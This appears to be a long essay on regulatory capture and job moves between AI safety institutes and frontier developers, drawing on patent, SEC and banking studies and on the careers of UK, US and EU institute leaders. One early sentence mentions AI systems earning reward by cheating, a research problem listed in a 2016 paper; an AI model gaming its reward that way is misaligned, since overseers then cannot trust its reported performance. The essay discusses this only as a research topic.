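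A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the worry into a research programme by listing five problems that engineers could study, such as how to stop a system from earning its reward by cheating. Its co-authors included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and later at the US centre.

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who had just spent nine months at the US centre, discussed its reach in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk at the research group FAR.AI. He said it was "a good bet" that any AI safety organisation one visits near Berkeley has the foundation's support (Reich, 2025). The foundation has also funded training through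 MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. Some of their former participants work at the UK institute, and others at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2017 the foundation gave OpenAI $30 million.

The two main accounts of officials' beliefs therefore fit AI badly. In one, officials learn their beliefs from the industry, as bank regulators might learn from banks to trust markets. In the other, the beliefs develop apart from the industry, as the chemists' beliefs about ozone largely did. The testers didn't learn to worry about catastrophe from the industry, but they learned it from the same people who taught many of the developers' own safety staff.

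Reich also describes how these beliefs reached government. Around 2015, he says, people in the movement began to speak of "catastrophic" rather than "existential" risk, and later they showed national security officials how a model might help someone make a biological weapon. This got the officials' attention in a way that talk of extinction had not. Reich offers this account as his impression and can't name anyone who planned the change, but it fits the US centre's focus on national security.

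Other AI researchers influenced policy more openly. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes an open letter on safe and beneficial AI that drew more than 8,000 signatures, and a group of 52 experts that advised the European Commission. Commissioner Margrethe Vestager strongly indicated that the EU's coming AI law would build on the group's work. This looks like the influence of an epistemic community, but some of the 52 experts came from industry, so it is hard to say whose beliefs the Commission was adopting.

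### The charge that the community has its own agenda

Critics say a small and like-minded group has gained too much influence over public policy. Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community's forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions in 2024. According to the summary of their findings in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the community's members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and their close networks and shared jargon give them influence but may also lead them to think alike.

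Others object to what the community leaves out. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in *Science*, argued that the main technical agenda was too narrow to deal with present or future dangers. Large companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worried that the safety label could give harmful and exploitative systems a "veneer of safety". For example, even a good test of whether an AI system helps people make biological weapons will not show that a hiring program unfairly rejects older applicants.

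Critics are right that the US centre tests for a narrow range of problems. This doesn't show that the shared beliefs are wrong, and every technical ideology directs attention to some problems at the expense of others. *Epistemic Norms* proposes that safety researchers publish their materials and open their claims to challenge, so that outsiders don't have to take the group's word. This would help with errors in the tests, but less with the choice of what to test, which depends on what people think matters most.

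These worries surfaced at NIST in March 2024 in a dispute over hiring. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that some staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment to the new institute. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The story relied on two anonymous sources. After the appointment went ahead in April, Ars Technica found no public sign that any NIST employee was thinking of leaving. The Commerce Department doesn't comment on staffing, so someone may have left quietly, but the headline's "revolt" is stronger than the documented evidence supports.

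Criticism from Congress is better documented. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties complained that NIST had announced no competitive process for research grants connected with the institute. One possible recipient was RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism.

VentureBeat also spoke to Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who thought Christiano "extremely qualified" to work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But he understood why NIST's scientists might be apprehensive, since they were used to methodical measurement and the new institute was going to evaluate hypothetical risks. If he is right, the two groups held different technical ideologies. A measurement scientist may refuse to publish a number until another laboratory can reproduce it, while a safety researcher may think the harm could occur before the second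 laboratory finishes. NIST needed both kinds of people, and Christiano's politics may have mattered less than this difference in method.

### The charge that safety ideas serve the developers

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use safety research to steer governments away from binding law. A developer first promises to add certain protections if its tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. It describes the tests as rigorous, so the promise looks reliable. When lawmakers propose to make such promises compulsory, the developer replies that the science of testing is too immature. In 2024, when California was considering a safety bill, SB 1047, Amodei gave this immaturity as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." Governments then fund more research on testing, which makes the voluntary promises look more scientific while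 legislation is delayed.

Reich's experience supports part of this. He thought the voluntary testing arrangement served the companies' interests, because they could say they weren't grading their "own homework" and might protect themselves from liability. He often worried that people would treat the centre's tests as a certificate of safety, which its staff insisted they were not.

However, the companies' two statements can both be true. A test may be good enough to find a serious fault but too crude to prove that a model has none. Testing can also support binding law, as it does at the EU AI Office. Yew and Judge say that safety techniques may work as advertised even when they help companies avoid rules. Their evidence is mostly what companies said and what they stood to gain. It would be stronger if it included officials who had planned a binding rule and dropped it because testers persuaded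 them to wait.

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025; abstract reproduced on Longterm Wiki), Metcalf warns of almost the opposite outcome. He expects powerful organisations to use safety regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. For instance, if every developer must run costly tests, a trillion-dollar company can pay for them but a start-up may not be able to. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also worries that industry will steer safety rules to its own advantage. On this view, sincere campaigners can end up providing a moral justification for firms that mainly want fewer competitors.

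SB 1047 fits neither accusation well. The bill would have made developers test their largest models and follow written safety plans. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit from the safety community, co-sponsored it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. If safety ideas simply served the largest developers, advocates of those ideas would hardly have spent a year promoting a law that most of those developers wanted to stop. The bill also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared most start-ups. Amodei came from the same community as the bill's sponsors but used that community's science to argue for a looser law, so people who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about how strictly the government should regulate developers.

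Cultural capture could still influence how officials settle that question. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), seven of 17 experts named cultural capture through status as a way for the AI industry to gain influence, while 15 named agenda-setting. These are opinions about what might happen and don't measure how often it does.

The forest rangers Kaufman studied cared about the respect of other foresters, most of whom worked for the Forest Service. A tester at an AI institute may care just as much about the respect of other safety researchers, but some of them work for the developer whose model she is testing. She may find it easy to refuse a request from the developer's sales department and much harder to tell a former colleague on its safety team that his work isn't good enough.

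Her profession also gives her little support if she does. Reich compares AI with biology, where the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos in 2018. Journals wouldn't publish him and conferences wouldn't let him speak. Reich asked his audience to name an AI developer who had broken no law but suffered professionally for violating a norm, and said he was still waiting for an answer.

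## What job moves between regulators and industry do to enforcement

The revolving door is the movement of people, in either direction, between a regulator and the firms it oversees. A tester who finds it hard to criticise a former colleague's work may also hope to join that colleague's team next year. Shortly before taking over the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2009, Mary Schapiro told the Senate that officials who join a firm leave "everybody to wonder" whether they favoured it while in office.

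An official may go easy on a firm because she wants to work there. She may also be strict, because a record of hard cases shows employers how good she is. If she came from the industry, she may have brought useful knowledge, or she may still be loyal to her old employer.

### How the same ambition can make an official softer or tougher

A short formula shows why the hope of a better job can push an official either way:

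V = w_g + p(s)(w_f − w_g)

Here w_g is her government pay, w_f is what a firm would pay her, and s is how strict she is. p(s) is the chance that a firm hires her at that strictness, and V is her expected pay.

Suppose a regulator earns $100,000 and the firms she regulates would pay her $300,000. If she is lenient, she has a 50% chance of being hired, so her expected pay is $100,000 plus half of the $200,000 difference, or $200,000. If she is strict, her chance falls to 20%, because firms are less willing to hire someone who cost them money, and her expected pay is $140,000, or $60,000 less.

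Now suppose that the employers are law firms looking for people who win difficult cases. A lenient official has won few, so she has a 10% chance of being hired and an expected salary of $120,000. A strict one has a 40% chance and an expected salary of $180,000. Strictness now raises an official's expected salary by $60,000, although each job pays the same as before.

The prediction reverses because strictness lowers p in one case and raises it in the other. The pay gap multiplies the existing incentive without changing its direction, so a very large gap makes a lenient official more lenient and a strict one stricter.

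The formula leaves out a lot, including conscience and the risk of getting caught. It also omits the influence of an official's past employer, which doesn't depend on whether anyone will hire her next.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether to grant a patent and how much it covers. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million decisions made between 2001 and 2015 to the examiners' later jobs. Nearly all the examiners who moved into private patent work joined law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000. The office's letters name both the examiner and the law firm on the cover sheet, so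 each knows who the other is.

Patent examiners granted patents to firms that later hired them at a rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher than to other firms, a relative difference of 12.6% to 17.6%. An examiner who approves 65 of every 100 applications from other firms would approve about 74 to 77 of every 100 from her future employer.

Tabakovic and Wollmann compared the same examiner's decisions across firms and the same firm's applications across examiners, because a firm that hires examiners might file better applications, or an examiner who leaves might be generous to everyone. The office also assigns applications roughly at random within each specialised unit, so examiners can't easily choose the good ones from a favourite firm.

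It's harder to rule out that an examiner came to admire one firm's work, approved more of it and then applied there. But examiners were also more generous to other firms in their future employer's postal district, which they might well have considered working for. The favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while those who stayed at the office showed no such pattern. Examiners chose their universities before they had seen any firm's applications, so admiration for a firm's work can't explain this.

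The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Patents granted to an examiner's future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common but rough measure of an invention's importance.

This can happen without an explicit deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding or a social norm would leave the same pattern in the data. They also can't tell whether the prospect of a private job made examiners work harder overall, which could offset some of the damage.

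### Lawyers and bank regulators who gained from being strict

The SEC enforces American law on company accounts and the sale of investments, and many of its lawyers leave for firms that defend the companies it sues. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers had joined private law firms by the end of the data.

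The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally. It also counted how often each lawyer's future employer had defended clients against the SEC in the sample. A firm with more such cases has more use for someone who knows how the agency works.

Lawyers who went to these specialist firms had been tougher before they left. One more case on the future employer's count, roughly the difference between the median and the 75th percentile, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings, and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

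One explanation is that good lawyers win bigger cases and also get better job offers, in which case the prospect of leaving didn't change anyone's behaviour. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education and experience, and found tougher enforcement only among leavers who joined specialist firms. This is some evidence that talent isn't the whole explanation, though specialist firms may just be better at spotting it. The difference matters less for the public than for the theory, since the lawyers who left had done their jobs well either way.

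The favourable result had exceptions. SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms were weaker enforcers on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to the agency's senior officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC lawyers. In these settings, contacts may matter more than courtroom skill. Hayes (2015), in a published discussion of the study, considers how it measures the incentive to leave and the quality of oversight. The study's conclusion depends on both measures.

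Evidence from banking regulation also supports the idea that strictness helps regulators' careers, though less directly. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the career histories of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators from a professional networking site. Writing about the paper, the economist Cochrane (2014) noted that about 10% of the sample moved between regulation and industry each year.

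Lucca and colleagues compared US states and found that more people left bank regulation when enforcement was intense, and even more joined it. If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, one would expect more regulators to move to banks when enforcement was light. They propose a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which regulators acquire knowledge on the job that banks will pay for, especially when enforcement is intense.

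This study doesn't show how any particular regulator treated the bank that later hired her. A bank might hire many examiners during a crackdown and still prefer those who had been most lenient with it. Schooling also has a drawback, because officials who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules have a reason to make the rules complicated.

More recent work on senior regulators also fits this explanation. According to a summary of a 2024 paper by Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, the prospect of private jobs encourages senior officials to regulate and enforce actively, because doing so signals competence.

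### What officials bring from industry

A regulator who used to work at a bank may know where banks hide their losses, but she may also believe her old manager when he says there are none. There is little evidence on which effect matters more.

deHaan and colleagues had information on the previous jobs of a smaller group of SEC lawyers, covering 195 combinations of a lawyer and a case. Those who had come from private law firms got about the same results as everyone else. But a law firm isn't the company in the dock, so these lawyers may have had little loyalty to overcome. Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, an article from the University of Texas's business school, describes research in which regulators did favour their former employers, but less so as time passed.

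Two older studies of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, are weak evidence for either side because papers that cite them disagree about what they found. deHaan and colleagues cite them as showing that commissioners who came from the industry were more sympathetic to it, but add that party politics might explain this. A later paper by three other economists cites the same two studies as finding no bias towards industry.

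Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite's 1992 study of Australian nursing-home inspectors helps explain why such results are confusing. They separated three attitudes that people often lump together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems of particular homes, and lacking toughness. An inspector who had once managed a home might sympathise with a matron who couldn't find enough nurses, and still cite her for leaving patients unwashed. Makkai and Braithwaite treated capture as a problem that arises in particular situations, and thought that banning all job moves between regulators and industry was the wrong remedy.

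### What firms buy when they hire a former official

Strictness can raise or lower an official's chance of a job in industry, depending on what the employer wants from her. A firm that wants technical skill may admire an official who beat it, while one that wants someone her old colleagues will listen to has less use for an official who made enemies.

Officials who leave government usually take both knowledge and contacts with them, so it is hard to separate the value of each. A 2012 study by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen did so by looking at lobbyists who had once worked for US senators. When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell. Their knowledge of lawmaking had not changed, so clients must have been paying at least partly for access to the senator.

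Former SEC lawyers seem to have a similar advantage. SEC staff write to companies with questions about their public filings, and companies sometimes have to amend the filings as a result. The odds of an amendment were about 32% lower when a former SEC lawyer helped with the reply than when other lawyers did, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (2023). The result was driven by lawyers who had recently left the agency, which suggests that knowing the current staff helped, though fresher knowledge of the agency's habits could also explain it.

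Emery and Faccio (2025) examined this on a much larger scale in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, using the careers of 420,153 people in top jobs at 12,869 companies. More than half of the companies had at least one such person who had worked in a federal agency. They write in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that firms were almost twice as likely to win government contracts after they appointed former regulators. They think the firms mostly hired them for their expertise in winning and carrying out contracts, but concede that corrupt exchanges might be too rare to show up in so broad a sample.

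*How Firms, Bureaucrats, and Ministries Benefit from the Revolving Door* (2026) examines the first job every former Japanese civil servant took after leaving government. It finds that senior officials from the elite economic ministries are more likely to join profit-making firms, which benefit from hiring them. All of this work measures what happens after officials leave, so it shows that former officials are valuable to firms, but not that they did anything wrong while in government.

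### Why the results differ

The patent and SEC studies can both be right, despite their seemingly opposite findings, because they measured different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether an examiner favoured one firm over others, while deHaan and colleagues tested whether a lawyer was tough in general. An ambitious official could build a reputation for toughness with most companies and still go easy on the one she wants to work for.

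Something similar seems to happen among private-sector analysts who rate companies' debt. One study that deHaan and colleagues cite found that analysts who left to join a company they had rated were tough raters until their last year. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that such analysts gave their future employers ratings that were higher by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

The employers also want different things. A patent firm's clients want patents, so an examiner who grants them helps the firm. A firm that defends companies against the SEC loses a case when the agency's lawyer is good, but if it then hires her, its next client will pay more for the team. Unlike the companies it defends, the firm makes money from tough enforcement.

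Some forms of leniency are also easier to observe than others. The patent data include both failed and successful applications, but the SEC data begin after the agency has filed charges, so a lawyer who quietly dropped an investigation of a friendly company wouldn't appear in them. To address this, deHaan and colleagues looked at cases with heavy press coverage, which would have been hard to drop, and found no difference. That result is reassuring, but it is indirect evidence about whether lawyers dropped other cases.

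Supervision may matter as well, because an official with a private motive has more room to act on it if nobody checks her work. Supervisors have to sign off on patent examiners' decisions, but they are busy and mostly approve whatever they receive. By contrast, a judge, the defendant and often the press can see an SEC trial lawyer's work.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) surveys this literature and also concludes that the revolving door's effect varies by agency, so averaging the studies would be a mistake. Predicting its effect at a new agency requires knowing who hires the agency's staff and for what, and who can see the staff's decisions.

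### Cooling-off rules

The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, a time after leaving office during which a former official may not take certain jobs or lobby former colleagues. Such a rule lowers the value of the outside job, w_f in the formula. Suppose it cuts w_f from $300,000 to $200,000. The official whose employers like leniency now gains $30,000 rather than $60,000 by being lenient. But the official whose employers like strictness also loses half of her reward. A cooling-off rule can therefore weaken enforcement in an agency where being strict helps an official's career.

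American federal law mostly leaves former officials free to take jobs in industry but restricts their contact with former colleagues, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* explains. For a year after leaving, senior officials may not contact their old agency on someone else's behalf. A former SEC lawyer under this ban can't sit in on a meeting with SEC staff, but she can tell a new colleague what to say there.

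An official counts as senior if her basic pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Someone earning $172,000 therefore has a reason to turn down a $1,000 raise. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) examined federal payroll data from 2004 to 2021 and found suspicious clusters of salaries just below the threshold in 33 agencies, including the SEC and other financial regulators. They estimate that 49% of staff in those agencies responded to the threshold and gave up an average of $6,400 a year, or 7.4% of the average salary.

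Those figures are less certain than they look. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), a summary of a draft from six months earlier, gives different ones: 13 agencies, 32% of staff and 5% of pay. The paper also says its data cover 22 million employees, while the summary gives 23 million "employee/year observations". The summary's description is more plausible, because the government has about two million civilian staff at any one time.

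The evidence for the clustering itself is much stronger. SEC salaries clustered below the threshold only after the agency lost its exemption from the rule in 2013. People who stayed just below the threshold were also more likely to leave government, and those who left were more likely to go into lobbying. They had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues earlier in their careers, then accepted fewer promotions as they approached the threshold.

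Because the rule covered the SEC only later, it also allowed a test of the effect on enforcement. Once the ban applied, SEC attorneys above the threshold became more active in enforcement, as one would expect if the hope of an outside job had been holding them back. This is in tension with the earlier finding that SEC lawyers gain from being tough, but both can be true. DeHaan and colleagues measured how hard lawyers pushed existing cases, while Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured how much enforcement the attorneys undertook. A lawyer who wants a job at a defence firm might bring fewer cases and fight them harder.

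Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that agencies with clustered salaries issued fewer and less burdensome rules than other agencies. That comparison is weaker, because a financial regulator differs from the Department of Veterans Affairs in many ways besides its staff's ambitions. But they also found that the agencies with clustering were more independent of elected officials, with more control over their own budgets and lawsuits. Political insulation evidently doesn't stop the job market from influencing an agency, and it may make the agency's staff more valuable to employers.

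Congress has had the same trouble with thresholds. Under a 2007 law, congressional staff who earn at least 75% of a member's salary may not lobby their former employers for a year after leaving. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* used pay records from 2001 to 2016 and found that staff kept their salaries below the threshold. A rule covering particular posts regardless of salary would be harder to avoid this way, although people might then avoid those posts.

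Some officials start lobbying soon after they leave government, even with rules in place. Shaw (2026) reviewed lobbying records for the second quarter of 2026 and found that several people who had left the Trump White House were already lobbying the agencies they came from. President Trump had declined to issue an ethics pledge. A gas company less than five months old was paying $380,000 a quarter for a lobbyist who had run oil and gas leasing policy at the Interior Department until that spring.

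### The cost to recruitment

A cooling-off rule makes government work less attractive to anyone who might want to leave it later. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated the trade-off between reducing leniency and recruiting staff, using an economic model fitted to their data. Doubling the one-year ban would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of staff by 0.13%. Abolishing it would raise leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. These effects are small, partly because many people can avoid the ban by staying under the threshold. The earlier draft estimated that doubling the ban would reduce leniency by 2%, four times as much, so the model is a rough guide at best.

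Elections provide better evidence that such rules change who serves. In a 2025 brief for the Cato Institute, Raymond Fisman and his co-authors compared American states that adopted revolving-door laws at different times between 1968 and 2022. The laws reduced the number of new candidates for each state legislative district by 0.12, from an average of 0.91. Sitting legislators became more likely to run again, and moderates dropped out more than people with extreme views, perhaps because money was not what drew extremists to politics.

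The last finding is about legislators, but it may also apply to a technical agency. If a rule deters people who care about their future earnings, the agency will depend more on people who join out of conviction. These people may be harder to tempt, but they may also agree with each other too much.

Regulators already struggle to keep staff. Of the people who entered bank regulation in 1988, 88% were still there three years later, compared with only 64% of those who entered in 2008, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*. The best educated left soonest. Higher pay narrows the gap in the formula and so reduces the temptation without making the job less attractive, but the form of pay matters. Research summarised in ProMarket finds that performance pay makes regulators work harder but also encourages the most productive to quit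 for industry.

### What carries over to AI

None of these studies covers AI testers, whose job market differs from all the markets the studies describe. A patent examiner who annoys one law firm can apply to many others, but only a few companies build the most capable models, so a tester who annoys one of them loses a good part of her job prospects. Patent examiners were generous even to firms that only might have hired them, and almost every developer an AI tester evaluates is a potential employer.

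A larger pay gap raises the money an official has at stake in each of these decisions. In the first invented example, leniency raised the official's chance of a job by 30 percentage points, which was worth $60,000 when industry paid $200,000 more than government. If a developer paid $1 million more, the same 30 points would be worth $300,000, three times her government salary.

Strictness might not hurt her chances, though. Developers want to find faults in their own models before criminals do, and a tester who gets a model to explain how to break into a power grid has shown the skill they pay for. But they may not want someone who then insists that the release should wait. The formula treats strictness as a single quantity, but an AI tester's strictness includes at least finding faults and pressing for delay, and a developer could reward the first and punish the second. If so, the revolving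 door would produce testers who are very good at finding faults but rather relaxed about what should happen next. That would be a problem for a regulator, but it might hardly affect an evaluator with no power to delay a release.

Lawyers who leave the SEC also mostly join law firms, which don't pay the damages those lawyers won at the agency. But a developer that hires a government tester is the same company that would have lost money from any delay the tester caused. Independent testing organisations could hire departing testers, as law firms hire SEC lawyers, if there were enough of these organisations with enough money to compete for staff.

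Secrecy probably gives testers even less reason to be strict. A lawyer who wins a large case against a company can show the court record to any firm in the country. If a tester's report stays unpublished, perhaps only the developer it criticises will ever know how good it was. She then loses one potential employer by being strict, without impressing the others. Publishing more results under testers' names would let rival developers and other employers see their work, although every developer would also learn which testers to worry about.

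Ordinary safeguards against conflicts of interest are hard to use in small teams. An agency with hundreds of lawyers can take someone off a case when she starts talking to the other side about a job. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, and perhaps only three or four of them can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. If one of them is negotiating a job with the model's developer, her colleagues have to either accept the conflict of interest or take her off the evaluation and leave a gap in the test.

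A ban on contact, like the American one, would do little about any of this. It reduces the value of people whom firms hire to talk to their former colleagues, but a developer that hires a tester to find faults in its next model doesn't need her to do that. A ban on taking the job would affect her much more. However, AI changes so fast that her skills may soon be out of date, so a year away from the newest models could set her back more than a year away from the SEC would set back a lawyer. Many good candidates would probably refuse to join the regulator on those terms.

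The Revolving Door Project (2026), an American watchdog group, describes the hiring of former Biden officials as one of the AI industry's tools for getting lax rules and lucrative contracts. A list of hires can't establish that, because it would look the same whether the companies were rewarding leniency or hiring for skill. Tabakovic and Wollmann could tell the difference only because the patent office recorded each decision, who made it and which firm it affected.

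An AI institute could keep the same kind of record, listing who tested each model, what they recommended and where they worked next. With a few dozen testers, the institute might need many years of data to detect even a large average effect. But a reviewer could use the record to check individual cases, such as that of a tester who downgraded the power-grid fault in March and accepted the developer's job offer in April.

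## Where the staff of AI institutes come from and where they go

Trimberger judged officials by where they came from and by the ties they formed once they held high office. Both tests are easiest to apply to the leaders of AI institutes, because governments announce their appointments and journalists report their departures. Much less is public about the engineers who examine the models.

### The UK institute's leaders

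In March 2025 AISI's team page listed six leaders, at least three of whom had worked for or invested in a frontier developer. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had been governance lead at OpenAI until 2023, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025). In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, splitting her time between Downing Street and the institute. Geoffrey Irving, a research director and later chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, as he recalls in *Why I joined AISI*. Ian Hogarth, the chair, was a technology investor and an early backer of Anthropic, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

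If we substitute frontier developers for Trimberger's landlords, all three fail her first test, Hogarth most clearly, because he had owned a share of the business.

The institute's two most recent directors came from government. Adam Beaumont, who succeeded Oliver Ilott as interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. His official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, mentions crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents. He easily passes the first test, but that doesn't make him neutral. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that his appointment would cement the institute's focus on national security, so GCHQ may have influenced the institute's priorities even if no developer did.

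Henry de Zoete replaced Beaumont in August 2026. He had long advised the government on technology and had helped to set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. He had also founded Look After My Bills, a start-up that went through the Silicon Valley investor Y Combinator in 2018. That company didn't build frontier models, so he passes too, at least on a strict reading of "industry". (UKTN adds that the government has scrapped the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although the institute's website still named it as the parent body in November.)

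The UK therefore took some of its leading scientists from AI developers and its recent directors from government. This is a sensible division of labour, but a director without a laboratory background has to rely on the scientists to judge how serious a fault is.

### The first American team

By April 2024 the US centre had seven leaders, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Most came from the federal government or universities. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic adviser to President Biden, and an official told TIME that she had worked on his executive order on AI from the beginning. Adam Russell had managed research programmes for defence and intelligence agencies, and Mara Campbell had helped run another part of the Commerce Department.

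Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, is the only one whose entry in the announcement lists a job at a frontier developer. At OpenAI, he ran the language model alignment team and pioneered a now-standard method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and started a project to evaluate developers' models, which became the independent organisation METR.

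Whether Christiano passes the first test depends on how far back it goes. He came to government from a non-profit, but he had learned much of his trade at OpenAI. The second test doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers only ties that officials form in office. Christiano had written a well-known paper with Dario Amodei in 2016, long before the US centre or Anthropic existed. Such a friendship could influence an official more than a former salary, and neither of Trimberger's tests would detect it.

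Stanford kept paying the philosopher Rob Reich while he worked as a federal official at the centre. Reich told an audience at FAR.AI that one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. American law allows outside organisations, often universities or foundations, to pay people who work full-time as federal employees. The centre used this arrangement partly because Congress had given it no money, and it ran on what Reich called "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget.

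There is little harm in a university paying a philosopher who deals with civil society groups. But an agency that has little money and borrows its staff has to care who is willing to lend them. If a foundation with strong views on AI paid for half the testers, those testers might not be independent even though they had no ties to industry.

The American leaders were better insulated from the developers than the British ones. One of the seven Americans had worked for a developer, while at least three of the six British leaders had worked for or invested in one. The American team also had far less money. If insulation alone made a testing body powerful, the American team should have had the advantage.

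Later directors had little time to use whatever independence they had. In April 2026 Collin Burns lost the job after four days over his ties to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. His successor, Chris Fall, had worked at the Office of Naval Research, the Department of Energy and the non-profit research organisation MITRE (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). None of these is a frontier developer. Fall left in July after three months, and a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, then took on the centre alongside that job.

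### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office's first director, Lucilla Sioli, came from inside the European Commission, where she had run the directorate for AI and digital industry, so she passes the first test. But her old directorate's work included helping European technology companies to grow, and officials can spend years working with an industry without joining it. Such long contact is close to what Evans meant by embeddedness.

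The specialists who evaluate models matter at least as much as the director. The Office's staff totals don't show how many of these specialists came from developers. Its rigid pay scales probably make it hard to attract people from developers, which would leave the Office more insulated from industry but with less expertise.

The named British and American careers are easier to compare side by side.

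| Official | Previous post | Post at the institute | Next post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jade Leung | Governance lead at OpenAI | UK chief technology officer | Vice-chair of the institute and part-time fellow at the Hoover Institution |
| Geoffrey Irving | Team leader at OpenAI, then at DeepMind | UK research director, then chief scientist | Founder of a new research non-profit and adviser to the institute |
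| Adam Beaumont | Chief AI officer at GCHQ | UK interim director | GCHQ |
| Henry de Zoete | Government adviser and start-up founder | UK director from August 2026 | Still in post |
| Ian Hogarth | Technology investor | UK chair from June 2023 | Still chair in mid-2026 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House economic adviser | First US director | Head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, then the Alignment Research Center | US head of AI safety | Still listed in November 2025 |
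| Rob Reich | Stanford professor | US senior adviser | Stanford |
| Chris Fall | MITRE, then adviser in the Commerce Department | US director, April to July 2026 | Not announced when he resigned |

### Who has gone to a developer

Kelly's is the only confirmed move in the table from an AI institute to a frontier developer. She left the US centre in February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump took office. Concordia's short profile, *Elizabeth Kelly*, lists her current job as head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic. As director, she oversaw the agreements that let the centre test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

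Trimberger's second test is about ties that officials form in office, and Kelly's later job doesn't show that she had formed any. The centre needed those agreements to do its work, whoever ran it, and OpenAI signed one too. Still, Kelly negotiated with a company that later employed her, and outsiders can't check what she expected at the time. Mary Schapiro's worry about leaving "everybody to wonder" applies here even if Kelly did nothing wrong.

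At least four of the six British leaders on the 2025 team page had left the posts they then held by November 2026. Ilott went on to run the government's AI Taskforce, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung gave up her two full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair and became security adviser to the AI Taskforce. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI*, an essay on his website, that he is moving back to the San Francisco area for family reasons and will start a non-profit there. AISI's *Careers* page lists Yarin Gal as a former research director but doesn't give his next job.

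Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create the institute, announced his departure in August 2024 after two years as a government adviser, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

As far as Reich knew, most of the people hired under Biden were still at the American centre in March 2025. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* still listed Christiano as head of AI safety that November. A year later, AP reported that the centre had "experienced departures", but did not say how many people had left or where they had gone.

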